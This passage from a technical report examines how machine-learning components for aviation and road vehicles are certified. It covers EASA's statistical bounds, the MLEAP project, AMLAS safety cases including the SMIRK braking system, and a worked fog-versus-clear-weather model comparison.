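Issue 2 is not binding, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, though the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects. According to EASA's announcement of Issue 2, rulemaking task RMT.0742 will turn the guidance into generic rules and acceptable means of compliance. In November 2025, the agency published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to each aviation domain. In a paper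 for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed NPA 2025-07 among its recent work, but no second proposal.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. EASA took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

Industry is writing its own standard alongside these rules. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, are jointly preparing a process for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain AI. EUROCAE numbers the document ED-324, and SAE numbers it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development, so an applicant cannot yet claim compliance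 with a published version.

### A guarantee from a test set

The simplest bound uses only a finished model and a test set. Let *R* be the model's true error rate and *R̂* its error rate on *n* independent test items. Each item contributes a value *X*ᵢ, which is 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that *R̂* and *R* differ by ε or more:

1. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can be much larger than its average. Applied to an exponential, it gives P(*R̂* − *R* ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−*sn*ε) · E[e^(*sn*(*R̂* − *R*))] for any positive *s*.
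2. Because the items are independent, the expected value on the right is a product of *n* factors, E[e^(*s*(*X*ᵢ − *R*))]. Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most e^(*s*²/8).
3. The probability is therefore at most e^(−*sn*ε + *ns*²/8). This is smallest at *s* = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2*n*ε²).
4. The same limit applies to deviations in the other direction, so P(|*R̂* − *R*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²).

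This is the earlier bound for a fixed list of models, with only one model on the list. Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At 95% confidence, an applicant needs about 18,400 items to estimate the error rate to within 1 percentage point, and about 1.84 million to estimate it to within 0.1 points. If the applicant only has to show that the true error rate is no more than 0.1 points higher than the measured one, 1.5 million items are enough.

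These numbers are high because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the error rate, so it has to hold even for a model that is wrong half the time. The normal approximation uses the standard error, which is smaller when errors are uncommon. Under that approximation, a model with a 5% error rate needs about 182,000 items for the same 0.1-point margin, and a model with a 1% error rate needs about 38,000.

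An applicant can calculate the size of the test set before training starts, so it could satisfy LM-04 by committing to values of *n*, ε and δ. It would then check the bound under LM-14 by running the planned test.

### A test without failures

For very rare errors, an interval of ±0.1 points is no help. A requirement of fewer than one error in 10,000 allows only 0.01%, a tenth of that margin. The applicant can instead plan a test that the model passes only if it makes no errors at all. A model with error rate *p* gets through *n* independent items without an error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To reject any model with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 or more at 95% confidence, *n* has to satisfy

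(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives *n* ≈ 30,000. Hoeffding's inequality would take about 150 million items to support the same claim from the same perfect result.

Good models often fail this test. A model that errs once in 20,000 items has half the permitted error rate, but only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 items without an error. At one error in 100,000, the chance rises to 74%. An applicant can plan a longer test that allows a few errors, with about 47,400 items for one error and 63,000 for two. The applicant has to fix the number of allowed errors beforehand, because extending the test after the first error would give the model a second chance that the calculation does not include.

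The 30,000 items also have to be independent. If a system that finds runways in camera images is correct on 30,000 frames, but those frames come from only 300 landing approaches, the applicant may in effect have 300 items, as with the repeated stop-sign frames earlier. A sample of 300 supports a claim that the error rate is below 1%, not below 0.01%.

### Bounds from training data and model complexity

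Statistical learning theory offers bounds on a model's error that need no separate test set. They start from the training error and add an allowance for how easily the model could have fitted its training data by chance. The classic measure of this is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can divide into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines can divide three suitably placed points on a sheet of paper in every way, but they cannot do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

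For a family with VC dimension *d* and *n* training examples, EASA gives the bound

*G* < √((*d* · ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*).

A linear classifier with ten inputs has a VC dimension of 11, and the formula requires about 1.4 million training examples to limit its gap to 1 point. The CIFAR-10 network from the start of this report had about 1.6 million parameters. If its VC dimension equalled its parameter count, the same limit would require about 200 billion training images, but the network was trained on 50,000.

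| Method | What it supports at 95% confidence | Independent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, test data | Error rate known to within 1 point | 18,400 |
| Hoeffding, test data | Error rate known to within 0.1 points | 1.84 million |
| Failure-free test | Error rate below 0.01% | 30,000 |
| VC bound, linear classifier with ten inputs | Gap below 1 point | 1.4 million |
| VC bound, *d* = 1.6 million | Gap below 1 point | 200 billion |

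The last figure is so large because a standard network can also fit 50,000 random labels, which produced a gap of 90 points in the experiment described earlier. A VC bound depends on the family of models and the amount of data, but not on whether the labels are correct or random. With 50,000 examples, the bound must therefore be at least 90 points, even when the labels are correct and the network generalises well.

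PAC-Bayes bounds can be tighter because they depend on what training actually produced. The developer chooses a probability distribution *P* over models before seeing the training data, and training yields another distribution, *Q*. In a common form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average true error under *Q* ≤ average training error under *Q* + √((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*n*/δ)) / (2*n*)).

KL(*Q*‖*P*) measures how far *Q* has moved from *P*. With 50,000 training examples, the bound adds about 22 percentage points to the training error if the KL is 5,000, but only 3.3 if it is 100. Training a large network usually moves *Q* far from any *P* that the developer could have chosen without seeing the data, which makes the KL large. The developer can reduce it by using part of the data to choose *P* and the rest to calculate the bound. The guarantee still applies to the average over models drawn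 from *Q*, so a further argument is needed to extend it to the one fixed network in an aircraft.

EASA also mentions compression as a way to strengthen generalisation bounds. The reasoning is the same as in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, but applied to training data. If a developer can use a code fixed in advance to compress a trained network to 10,000 bits without changing its answers, the network's generalisation gap is at most 5.9 points with a million training examples. This bound is informative, but far too wide for a component that has to be right 99.99% of the time.

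EASA draws a similar conclusion from a 2020 study with Daedalean, a company that develops machine learning for aircraft. It finds that these bounds are often too loose for large models without an unreasonable amount of training data. It expects that tighter bounds may become usable. Until then, it accepts bounds from the testing phase, which require a large test set.

### What MLEAP tested

EASA (2024) describes the Machine Learning Application Approval project, MLEAP, as a search for concrete ways to meet the learning-assurance objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out over two years. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, describe three use cases:

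- A speech recogniser transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong whatever the accent, noise or speed of speech.
- An inspection system looks for dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%.
- A neural network replaces the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, and has to reproduce them completely.

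The project team first compared several generalisation bounds on very small models and datasets, then applied them to the aviation systems. Results varied with the model's architecture, so a conclusion about one method did not carry over easily to others. The team warns that some complexity measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who used such a measure to choose between models could choose the worse one.

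The bounds were precise enough for moderately sized networks to increase confidence that performance on the test data would persist, but they were inconclusive for deep networks. This agrees with the arithmetic above. It also leaves a gap in EASA's scheme, because applicants are likely to want deep networks for images and speech, and will have to rely mainly on test data for them.

Galibert and colleagues therefore recommend supplementing bounds with statistical hypothesis tests, simulated scenarios, error analysis and conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers with a stated chance of including the right one. They also propose a development process in six steps:

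1. Estimate how much data the task needs, and check that the data is complete and representative.
2. Design the model for the operating conditions, and choose the performance measures and acceptance criteria.
3. Train the model, then evaluate its generalisation and robustness, using measures that matter to the industry as well as technical ones.
4. If it misses its targets, go back and improve the data.
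5. Check performance again in the target environment.
6. Repeat the evaluations if the system's requirements change.

The fourth step risks overfitting to the test set unless the team uses new test data in the next round, as EASA advises.

They also question how much a 95% accuracy target means without knowing which cases make up the other 5%. Suppose an inspection system is tested on 900 dents and 100 lightning strikes and misses 50 of the 1,000. It finds 95% of the damage, but if all 50 misses are lightning strikes, it finds only half of those. A bound on the overall error rate would not reveal this.

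### What the number leaves out

EASA's demand has a clear advantage over a general statement that a model generalises well, because the applicant commits before training to a limit that can be shown to be wrong, and an assessor can check the sample size, the confidence level and the arithmetic. However, Galibert and colleagues point out that guarantees are hard to provide because the bounds rest on assumptions about data quality. Every formula above assumes that operational inputs come from the same distribution as the sampled data.

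A change in the weather is enough to break that assumption. Suppose the runway system makes no errors on a test of 30,000 independent images, of which 600 (2%) show heavy rain. The result supports an overall error rate below 0.01%, but the 600 heavy-rain images support only a rate below 0.5% in heavy rain. If an airline then uses the system on routes where 20% of approaches take place in heavy rain, the overall error rate could be 0.1%, ten times the claimed limit. The test contained no snow, so it supports no claim about snow.

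The evidence for the assumption is much weaker than the arithmetic that depends on it. EASA wants data that is representative (it follows the right distribution) and complete (it covers the operating domain). It suggests dividing the domain into cells and counting the examples in each, or using statistical tests to compare the distribution of, say, altitude or time of day. For images, it concedes that nobody can list all possible backgrounds. Galibert and colleagues found no tool that measured completeness or representativeness directly, and every method they tried needed careful expert analysis.

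The two aims also conflict. A developer has to add examples of rare conditions to cover them properly, but the data then no longer has the same mix as real operations. An error rate from such a test set needs reweighting by how often each condition occurs in operation.

A bound is still useful because it quantifies the uncertainty that comes from the limited number of samples. It should not count as evidence that the samples were the right ones, so an assurance argument needs a separate claim for that, with its own evidence.

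### Supporting the assumption in operation

A defined operating domain limits the conditions under which the assumption must hold. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the domain also guides data selection. If the domain excludes snow, the lack of snowy images does not undermine the bound, but somebody has to prevent the system from operating in snow.

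EASA asks applicants to show that the test data covers the whole domain and that their evaluation covers all pairs of the domain's parameters. For the stop-sign detector's six conditions, that would mean covering 183 pairs of levels, such as dense fog with strong glare, instead of all 1,728 combinations. Testing pairs makes the task manageable but could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide.

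The model also has to stay the same, since a bound applies only to the version the applicant tested. EASA does not currently accept systems that keep learning in operation. The United Kingdom's military aviation regulator similarly recommends that early applications use fixed models within a defined operating domain, which it calls an operational design domain (MAA, 2025). If an applicant moves an approved system to another airport, EASA expects new bounds and a new check against test data, even if the model is identical.

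Run-time monitoring can detect when the assumption stops holding. EASA's September 2026 paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect data drift, falling performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Drift in a recorded condition can show up quickly. If 2% of the test images showed heavy rain, six or more approaches in heavy rain among the first 100 would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so a rise to 20% would soon be obvious. A rise in the error rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 approaches would take far longer to notice, because errors would still be rare and someone would have to recognise each one.

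A monitor can also check each input and hand control to the pilot if the input appears to be outside the domain. The safety argument then has to account for the monitor's mistakes. Suppose one approach in 1,000 is outside the domain, the monitor catches 90% of these, and the model errs on half of those it misses. These errors alone would occur once in 20,000 approaches, which is half of an allowance of 1 in 10,000. If the monitor also raised a false alarm on 1% of normal approaches, pilots would receive about 11 false alarms for every correct one. The applicant therefore has to test the monitor on independent data too, including conditions that its developers did not use to build it.

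## Two road-vehicle safety cases built with AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building safety cases. It includes, at a fixed place in the safety case, the claim that the test data suits the conditions of use. The method is mainly for components trained on labelled examples before release. At each of six stages (scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment), developers fill in an argument template with their own evidence.

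Paterson and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with their hypothetical stop-sign detector, which has no test results. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied it to a pedestrian emergency-braking system that they built and tested in a simulator. They believe this was the first complete use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors.

### From safety requirements to a test score

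Paterson and colleagues set two requirements besides the 95% requirement for finding stop signs. The probability of reporting a nonexistent stop sign must be below 1% in each frame, because a car that stops for no reason may cause a rear-end collision. The detector must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

They translate all three into a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which the detector must reach across the listed ranges of weather, lighting, obscuration and damage to the sign. For one type of object, this score is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of signs found). A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

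A detector can reach this score and still fail the first requirement. A detector that finds 90% of the signs, never finds the other 10% and never reports a false one has an average precision of 0.90, but it misses twice as many frames as the requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues do ask developers to show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements. The simplest way is to measure the miss rate directly as well as the average precision.

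The team also sets requirements for the data, including an equal number of images of each road sign and at least one example of every viable combination of conditions. Because the images come from Germany, the team has to remove signs that do not exist on British roads. It also finds too few images of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones.

The team then uses its development, internal test and verification data in turn. If no candidate passes the internal test, the team collects more data or reconsiders the requirements. After verification, it repeats the tests on the car's own hardware. The car uses a lighter software library that stores the model's weights less precisely, which may reduce performance.

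### The claims and their evidence

AMLAS numbers the claims in its arguments. The following ones concern learning and independent verification.

| Claim | What the team asserts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G4.2 | The selected model meets its safety requirements on the internal test data | Internal test results, with a justification that they are sufficient |
| G4.3 | The development approach was sufficient | Claims G4.5 to G4.7 |
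| G4.5 | The type of model is appropriate | Model development log: reasons for the choice |
| G4.6 | The model's parameters are appropriate | Model development log: how the developers tuned them |
| G4.7 | The development process is appropriate | Model development log: decisions in each round, and the tools used |
| G5.2 | Verification was independent of development | Verification log: how the team kept the data from the developers |
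| G5.9 | The verification data is sufficient to test the intent of the requirement in the operating context | A justification for the choice of data |

G5.2 and G5.9 need separate evidence because either can be true without the other. Sunny-day images kept from the developers would be independent, but they could not show that the detector works in fog. A well-chosen set of foggy images would not be independent if the developers had already studied it.

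*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) says the log must justify every key decision in the learning process and explain how the decision affects performance or robustness. In one of its sample entries, the developers set a classification threshold to keep the number of false positives in the development data below a limit. For the stop-sign detector, such an entry should also give the number of signs missed at that threshold, so that a reader can weigh the missed signs against the reduction in false positives.

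### Choosing from the Pareto front

Several candidate models may meet every requirement, each with different strengths. Hawkins and colleagues require the team to select the one that best meets the conflicting requirements. They describe these candidates as lying on a Pareto front. A model is on the front if no other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

For example, detector A misses 2% of signs and reports a false one in 0.8% of frames. Detector B misses 4% and reports a false one in 0.3% of frames, and detector C misses 4.5% and reports a false one in 0.5%. All three meet the first two requirements, but C is not on the Pareto front because B is better on both measures. To choose between A and B, the team has to compare how the two kinds of error affect the car. A detector that misses a sign in one frame may detect it in the next, so the team might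 accept more misses to avoid unnecessary stops. Hawkins and colleagues note that the right trade-off may also differ between rural and urban roads.

The guidance does not cover how sampling error affects the front. If a team scores 100 equally good detectors and the chance errors in the two measures are independent, about five will appear on the front (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2), and each of the others will look worse than another detector on both measures. The team should therefore score the leading candidates on fresh data before attributing their differences to a real trade-off.

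### Why developers do not see the verification data

The team that collects verification data tries to find realistic ways to make the model fail. As with the ten foggy frames discussed earlier, a developer who knew about these failures could fix them one by one without improving the model in general. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want to keep information about the verification data from developers so that they have to address the whole class of failures.

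They also want the degree of independence to match how critical the model is. For a medical system, this could mean verification data from different hospitals and a separate verification team.

This separation weakens once a model fails verification. AMLAS is iterative, and Paterson and colleagues suggest analysing the conditions in which the model failed and then collecting more data to improve it. The learning and verification stages of the 2021 guidance do not then require new verification data, but EASA warns that a new test set may be necessary, so a careful team would keep a second verification set in reserve.

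### Two gaps in the method

The 2021 guidance lets developers create and test models many times and sets no limit on how often they reuse the internal test data. In a footnote, it counts exposing that data to the development process as data leakage. Yet in one of its examples, developers examine the test images that a model got wrong, notice that many show bright sunlight, and collect more such images. This is sensible engineering, but such feedback can inflate a test score. The evidence for G4.2 is therefore best used to screen candidate models, and the log should record how many the team scored.

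The second gap is that verification data includes extra hard cases, so it needs the same reweighting as EASA's test data before it can be used to estimate the failure rate in use. For example, a verification set might contain 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 images of partly hidden signs in fog. A detector that finds 98% of the signs in the first group and 80% in the second scores 89% overall. If such foggy scenes make up 2% of real driving, the detector would find about 97.6% of signs on the road.

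This correction needs a reliable source for the 2%, such as driving records. It also assumes that the foggy test images are typical of fog, which may be false if the team chose them for their difficulty. A team can avoid this problem by splitting its verification data into a random sample for estimating the failure rate and a set of hard cases for finding weaknesses. Despite the higher average, the detector still has to meet its requirement in fog.

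Paterson and colleagues describe DeepCert, a formal verification tool that can prove that fog below a certain level will not change the model's answer on any image in the verification set. The proof covers only those images. In their illustrative graph, the detector's score falls below the required score when the fog level exceeds 0.5. The team then has to show what 0.5 means in metres of visibility and that the car will not encounter thicker fog.

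### How SMIRK works

Borg and colleagues deliberately gave their system, SMIRK, a narrow operating domain. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a detector based on YOLOv5s, a publicly available neural network. If the detector detects a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data. SMIRK brakes only if the image passes this check and satisfies a few rules of physical plausibility.

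The second network is meant to prevent "ghost braking", when the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues judge that this could be fatal and that the driver could not counteract it. Missing a pedestrian is even more severe, but the driver can still brake. The network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar images more accurately, so SMIRK rejects images with a large reconstruction error. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting that object in later frames.

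All the images come from a commercial driving simulator. Borg and colleagues ran 616 scenarios with each of eight pedestrian figures, varying the figure's speed, direction and distance from the car. They also used five geometric shapes as objects that should not trigger braking.

| Dataset | Pedestrian figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man, business casual woman, business man | Cylinder |
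| Internal test | Casual woman, business casual man | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Business woman, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

No figure appears in more than one dataset, which makes the test much stricter than a random split of frames would. One company led the model's development, and engineers from another ran the verification, which is good evidence for G5.2.

The development log is less complete. It records how the team trained the final network and set its confidence threshold, but it does not list any rejected candidates. Borg and colleagues selected models by average precision at a single level of box overlap, 0.5, because it is easier to interpret than the YOLOv5 default, which gives 90% of the weight to an average over ten levels. They warn that this choice builds trade-offs into model selection, so the whole team has to agree on it.

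### Test results

Borg and colleagues tested the detector alone and with the autoencoder, on about 140,000 internal test images and 209,000 verification images.

| Requirement | Internal test: detector alone | Internal test: with autoencoder | Verification: detector alone | Verification: with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
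| Miss at most 7% within 50 m | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Few five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

They conclude that the complete component meets every requirement, but for the last row this depends on which limit applies. Their list of requirements says that 99% of the sequences must have no more than one miss, so at most 1% may fail. Their results tables use a limit of 3% instead. The verification result of 2.3% is only within the 3% limit.

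The percentages in the first two rows are also slightly misleading because they count images without a pedestrian in the total. Without those images, the complete component found 98.0% of pedestrians within 80 metres on the verification data, compared with the reported 94.4%.

The third row shows why SMIRK needs the autoencoder. The developers chose a confidence threshold that gave 0.1% false detections per image on their validation data. On the internal test data, the rate was four times as high, and many of the errors were caused by cones and spheres, which the detector had never seen. The developers had not tuned the threshold on the test images, so the rise reflects distribution shift, not test-set overfitting.

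Some of these "false detections" are harmless, because a box around a real pedestrian counts as false if its overlap with the true box is less than 0.5. With the autoencoder in place, SMIRK rejected every geometric shape, so the remaining false detections were pedestrians with badly fitting boxes, and braking for them would have been correct.

### What the autoencoder cost

On the internal test data, the autoencoder removed 431 false detections within 80 metres and added only 20 missed pedestrians. On the verification data, it removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 misses. A team that justified the trade-off from its internal results would have greatly underestimated the number of added misses.

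The extra misses were very unevenly spread between the three figures. Each row below covers about 67,600 images at all distances.

| Figure in the verification data | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Business woman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Borg and colleagues looked most closely at the child, which they called the most troublesome part of the data. But nearly all of SMIRK's failures to detect the child were at more than 80 metres, outside the range the requirements cover. The extra misses caused by the autoencoder were all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. He appears in roughly 29,000 images at that range, so SMIRK missed him about 9% of the time. That exceeds the 7% limit, although the average for all three figures is well below it.

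Borg and colleagues do not discuss this result or its cause. One possible explanation is that the autoencoder had learned only from three adults in ordinary clothes and treated work clothing as unfamiliar. The team also required SMIRK to recognise pedestrians within 50 metres regardless of their appearance. The verification data was varied enough to reveal the problem, but the team compared only the average and the child's results with the limits.

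Adding the construction worker to the training data might solve the problem, but the team could then no longer use him as an independent test. They would need another figure in unfamiliar clothing to find out whether the autoencoder had improved in general.

SMIRK also performed poorly on pedestrians who were partly outside the camera's view. It missed 22% of them on the verification data, compared with 16% for the detector alone. Borg and colleagues expected this weakness and recorded it in their log of erroneous behaviour. The 1,031 images of these pedestrians are too few to affect the average much.

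### Tests of the complete system

The team then ran the whole braking system in the simulator. The chosen variables gave 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios, and the team selected 25 that covered every pair of values. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had hardly slowed from 16 m/s when it hit them. The test still passed because the requirement was to start braking.

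SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with geometric shapes. It also passed when the team repeated all 38 scenarios with small random changes.

These results do not rule out the problem with the construction worker. He appeared in only four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked in all four. Even if the 25 had been a random sample, a perfect result would show only that the failure rate was below about 11%, at 95% confidence.

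### The limits of simulated data

The pedestrian images in the verification set cover 1,848 scenarios of about 110 frames each, but they show only three figures. The miss rate within 50 metres was below 1% for two of the figures and about 9% for the third. More frames of these three figures would not help predict the miss rate for a fourth.

The scenes also vary very little. Borg and colleagues point out that almost nothing changes in the background except the clouds, and that only scripted objects appear. This particularly limits the examples of non-pedestrians. The detector learned to tell people from simple shapes only after the team added cylinders to its training data. A real road would also have animals, bushes and litter.

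Separating the figures does not solve this problem, because all three datasets come from the same simulator. If the detector relied on a peculiarity of the simulated images, the verification data would probably contain it too. The radar is also simplified, with the same signal for all pedestrians and another for all shapes. In earlier work, members of the team found that similar scenarios could give considerably different results in two simulators.

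Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They expect its requirements to carry over to real systems, and the data and deployment stages to need the most change. The safety case is therefore useful as a public example of how to organise the evidence, but its test results apply only to the simulator.

### Independent test data in SCSC-153 and ISO/PAS 8800

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network for safety engineers, publishes cross-industry guidance on autonomous systems as SCSC-153. In the third edition, SCSC (2022) assigns training and test data to the development team and describes verification data as a separate but "possibly overlapping" set that people outside the team may use for assurance. Even independent reviewers may therefore check the model on some images the developers have already used. AMLAS is stricter, since it calls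 for three separate datasets. A team that follows SCSC-153 should record any overlap and report the score on the unshared images separately.

SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) is a newer edition with the same broad scope. A safety case should state which edition it follows because the definitions may change between editions.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a document on artificial intelligence and safety in road vehicles from the International Organization for Standardization. Paterson and colleagues list it among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported, and report that it covers the verification and validation of learned components. An AMLAS safety case does not prove conformity with ISO/PAS 8800, so a car maker that claims to follow the document has to check its test data against it directly.

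## A worked example of choosing between two models and justifying the choice

SMIRK's developers did not list the candidates they rejected, so outsiders cannot see what they gave up by choosing the final network. The example below shows what a fuller record could look like. A car maker has to choose between two versions of a classifier that decides whether a camera image contains a stop sign. The company, models and results are invented, but the assessment methods come from published work.

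### How the better average depends on fog

The team trained model A on ordinary driving images. For model B, it replaced clear-weather images with foggy ones until 40% of the training images were foggy. It then tested both models on the same 10,000 images, each showing a different stop sign.

| Test images | Signs found by A | Signs found by B |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 in clear weather | 8,910 (99.0%) | 8,793 (97.7%) |
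| 1,000 in fog | 930 (93.0%) | 965 (96.5%) |
| All 10,000 | 9,840 (98.4%) | 9,758 (97.6%) |

The difference in clear weather is about seven standard errors, and the difference in fog is about 3.5. Chance is unlikely to explain either, so the trade-off looks real.

A has the higher average because only 10% of the test images show fog. If the share of fog is *f*, the averages in per cent are

A: 99.0 − 6.0*f*
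B: 97.7 − 1.2*f*.

The two models score equally when *f* = 1.3/4.8, so B leads once more than about 27% of the inputs are foggy. With 4,000 foggy images and 6,000 clear ones, B would have led by 97.2% to 96.6%. Which model scores higher on the test set therefore depends on how many foggy images the team happened to collect.

### A minimum score in each condition

Before training began, the company's safety engineers required the classifier to find at least 95% of signs in clear weather and at least 95% in fog. Both models easily meet the first requirement. For the second, B's standard error on 1,000 images is 0.58 points, so its one-sided 95% lower bound is

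96.5 − 1.645 × 0.58 ≈ 95.5%.

B passes. A fails, since even its upper bound is only 94.3%.

The engineers could reach this result without knowing how common fog is. In an average, high accuracy in clear weather can offset low accuracy in fog, as in the earlier example of an inspection system that found 95% of the damage but only half the lightning strikes. The classifier's accuracy on sunny days doesn't help a driver on a foggy road, which is a good reason to set a minimum for each condition.

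The team set the fog requirement before seeing the scores. This also matters, because the team could otherwise have chosen a requirement to justify whichever model it already preferred.

B's lower score in clear weather has a cost. The following figures assume that drivers encounter 10% of signs in fog.

| Signs encountered | Missed by A | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 900 in clear weather | 9.0 | 20.7 |
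| 100 in fog | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| All 1,000 | 16.0 | 24.2 |

B misses about eight more signs per thousand. It avoids 3.5 misses in fog but adds 11.7 in clear weather, so it reduces expected harm only if a miss in fog is at least 3.3 times as harmful. That is plausible because the driver also sees the sign later in fog and has less time to correct the mistake. If drivers encountered only 2% of signs in fog, a miss there would have to be 18 times as harmful. The company should either find evidence for such a ratio or say openly that it accepts more misses overall to meet a minimum standard in fog.

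### Estimating the operating mix

The company needs to know how common fog is in order to estimate this cost, though not to apply the requirement. Reliability engineers call the probability of each kind of input in use the operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, used it to estimate how often a classifier will be wrong. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method. They divide the possible inputs into cells and calculate

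λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i* and λᵢ the error rate within that cell. With only two cells, clear weather and fog, A's error rate is 0.9 × 1.0% + 0.1 × 7.0% = 1.6%.

Dong and colleagues use much smaller cells:

1. They make each cell so small that all the inputs in it should have the same correct label.
2. They estimate the probability of each cell from how densely the collected data points lie around it.
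3. They test the model on random variations within the cell to find its error rate there.
4. They add up the weighted error rates and calculate an upper confidence bound.

A demonstration with points on a square used 62,500 cells. The estimated error rate was 0.49% with the weights and 0.30% when every cell counted equally. Images have far too many possible cells for this, so the researchers compress the images first and test only a sample of cells.

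The weakest assumption is that the collected data reflects real use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it may be false, because developers often balance their training data deliberately. B's training data was balanced this way, so a team that used it to estimate the operational profile would conclude that 40% of driving takes place in fog, and that B therefore has the better average. Dong and colleagues suggest correcting the data with historical records or expert knowledge.

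The car maker could use its own driving records, but it should count trips instead of images because fog often lasts for a whole trip. If two out of 20 trips were foggy, the 95% interval for the share of foggy trips would run from about 1% to 32%. That range includes 27%, the share at which the two models' averages are equal, so 20 trips would be too few to show which model has the better average. With 40 foggy trips out of 400, the interval would be about 7% to 13%, which is entirely below 27%.

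*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which concerns groups of language-model agents, also treats the operational profile as uncertain. Its method does not rely on a single prior belief about usage when there are few records. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) illustrates how much the profile can matter. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, so a user with nine tasks of the first kind for every one of the second could expect about 87%, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%.

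The main recent advance for driving is a method that keeps a separate estimate, with its own uncertainty, for each situation. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) tested it on an object detector and a public collection of driving images. The detector found 65.3% of people overall and 65.0% on clear days. In fog at dawn or dusk it found only five of 22, which the method converts to an estimate of 25% with high uncertainty.

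Weighting the situations by how often they occurred gave the same overall figure as pooling all the images, but Herd and colleagues' measure of uncertainty was 21 times as large. Pooling had hidden how little was known about the rare situations. The method still assumes that the error rate is roughly constant within each situation and that each image is labelled with the correct situation. When the researchers deliberately labelled some clear-day results as foggy, the estimate for fog became too favourable.

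### Allowing for fog outside the operating domain

The car's operating domain includes fog with a visibility of at least 100 metres. The test images cover that range, but drivers will sometimes enter thicker fog. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, combine the two risks in one bound:

P(failure) ≤ *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*.

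Here *p* is the highest in-domain failure rate consistent with the test results, and *q* is the probability that an input lies outside the domain. The bound assumes that the model fails on every such input, because nobody can test a representative sample of them.

Kläs and colleagues also illustrate their method with a stop-sign classifier whose target is to miss no more than 0.2% of signs without a warning. They extend the calculation one factor at a time.

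| Factors included | Highest value allowed for *p* |
|---|---|
| Test errors only | 0.20% |
| Also a 0.05% chance of leaving the domain | 0.15% |
| Also warnings that catch 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| Also a location check that catches 49.5% of departures | 0.25% |
| Also wrong labels on 0.1% of the test images | 0.15% |

The value of *p* includes a margin for sampling error. At the required 99.99% confidence, the first row allows fewer than 149 misses on 100,000 test images, although 0.2% would be 200. The last row is a warning for any team with a very strict target, because even a few wrong labels can hide as many failures as the target allows.

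Suppose the invented company wants its 5% limit on misses to hold for all foggy driving, including fog outside the domain. Its experts estimate that 0.5% of the signs encountered in fog will be in fog that is too thick. The highest value allowed for *p* is then

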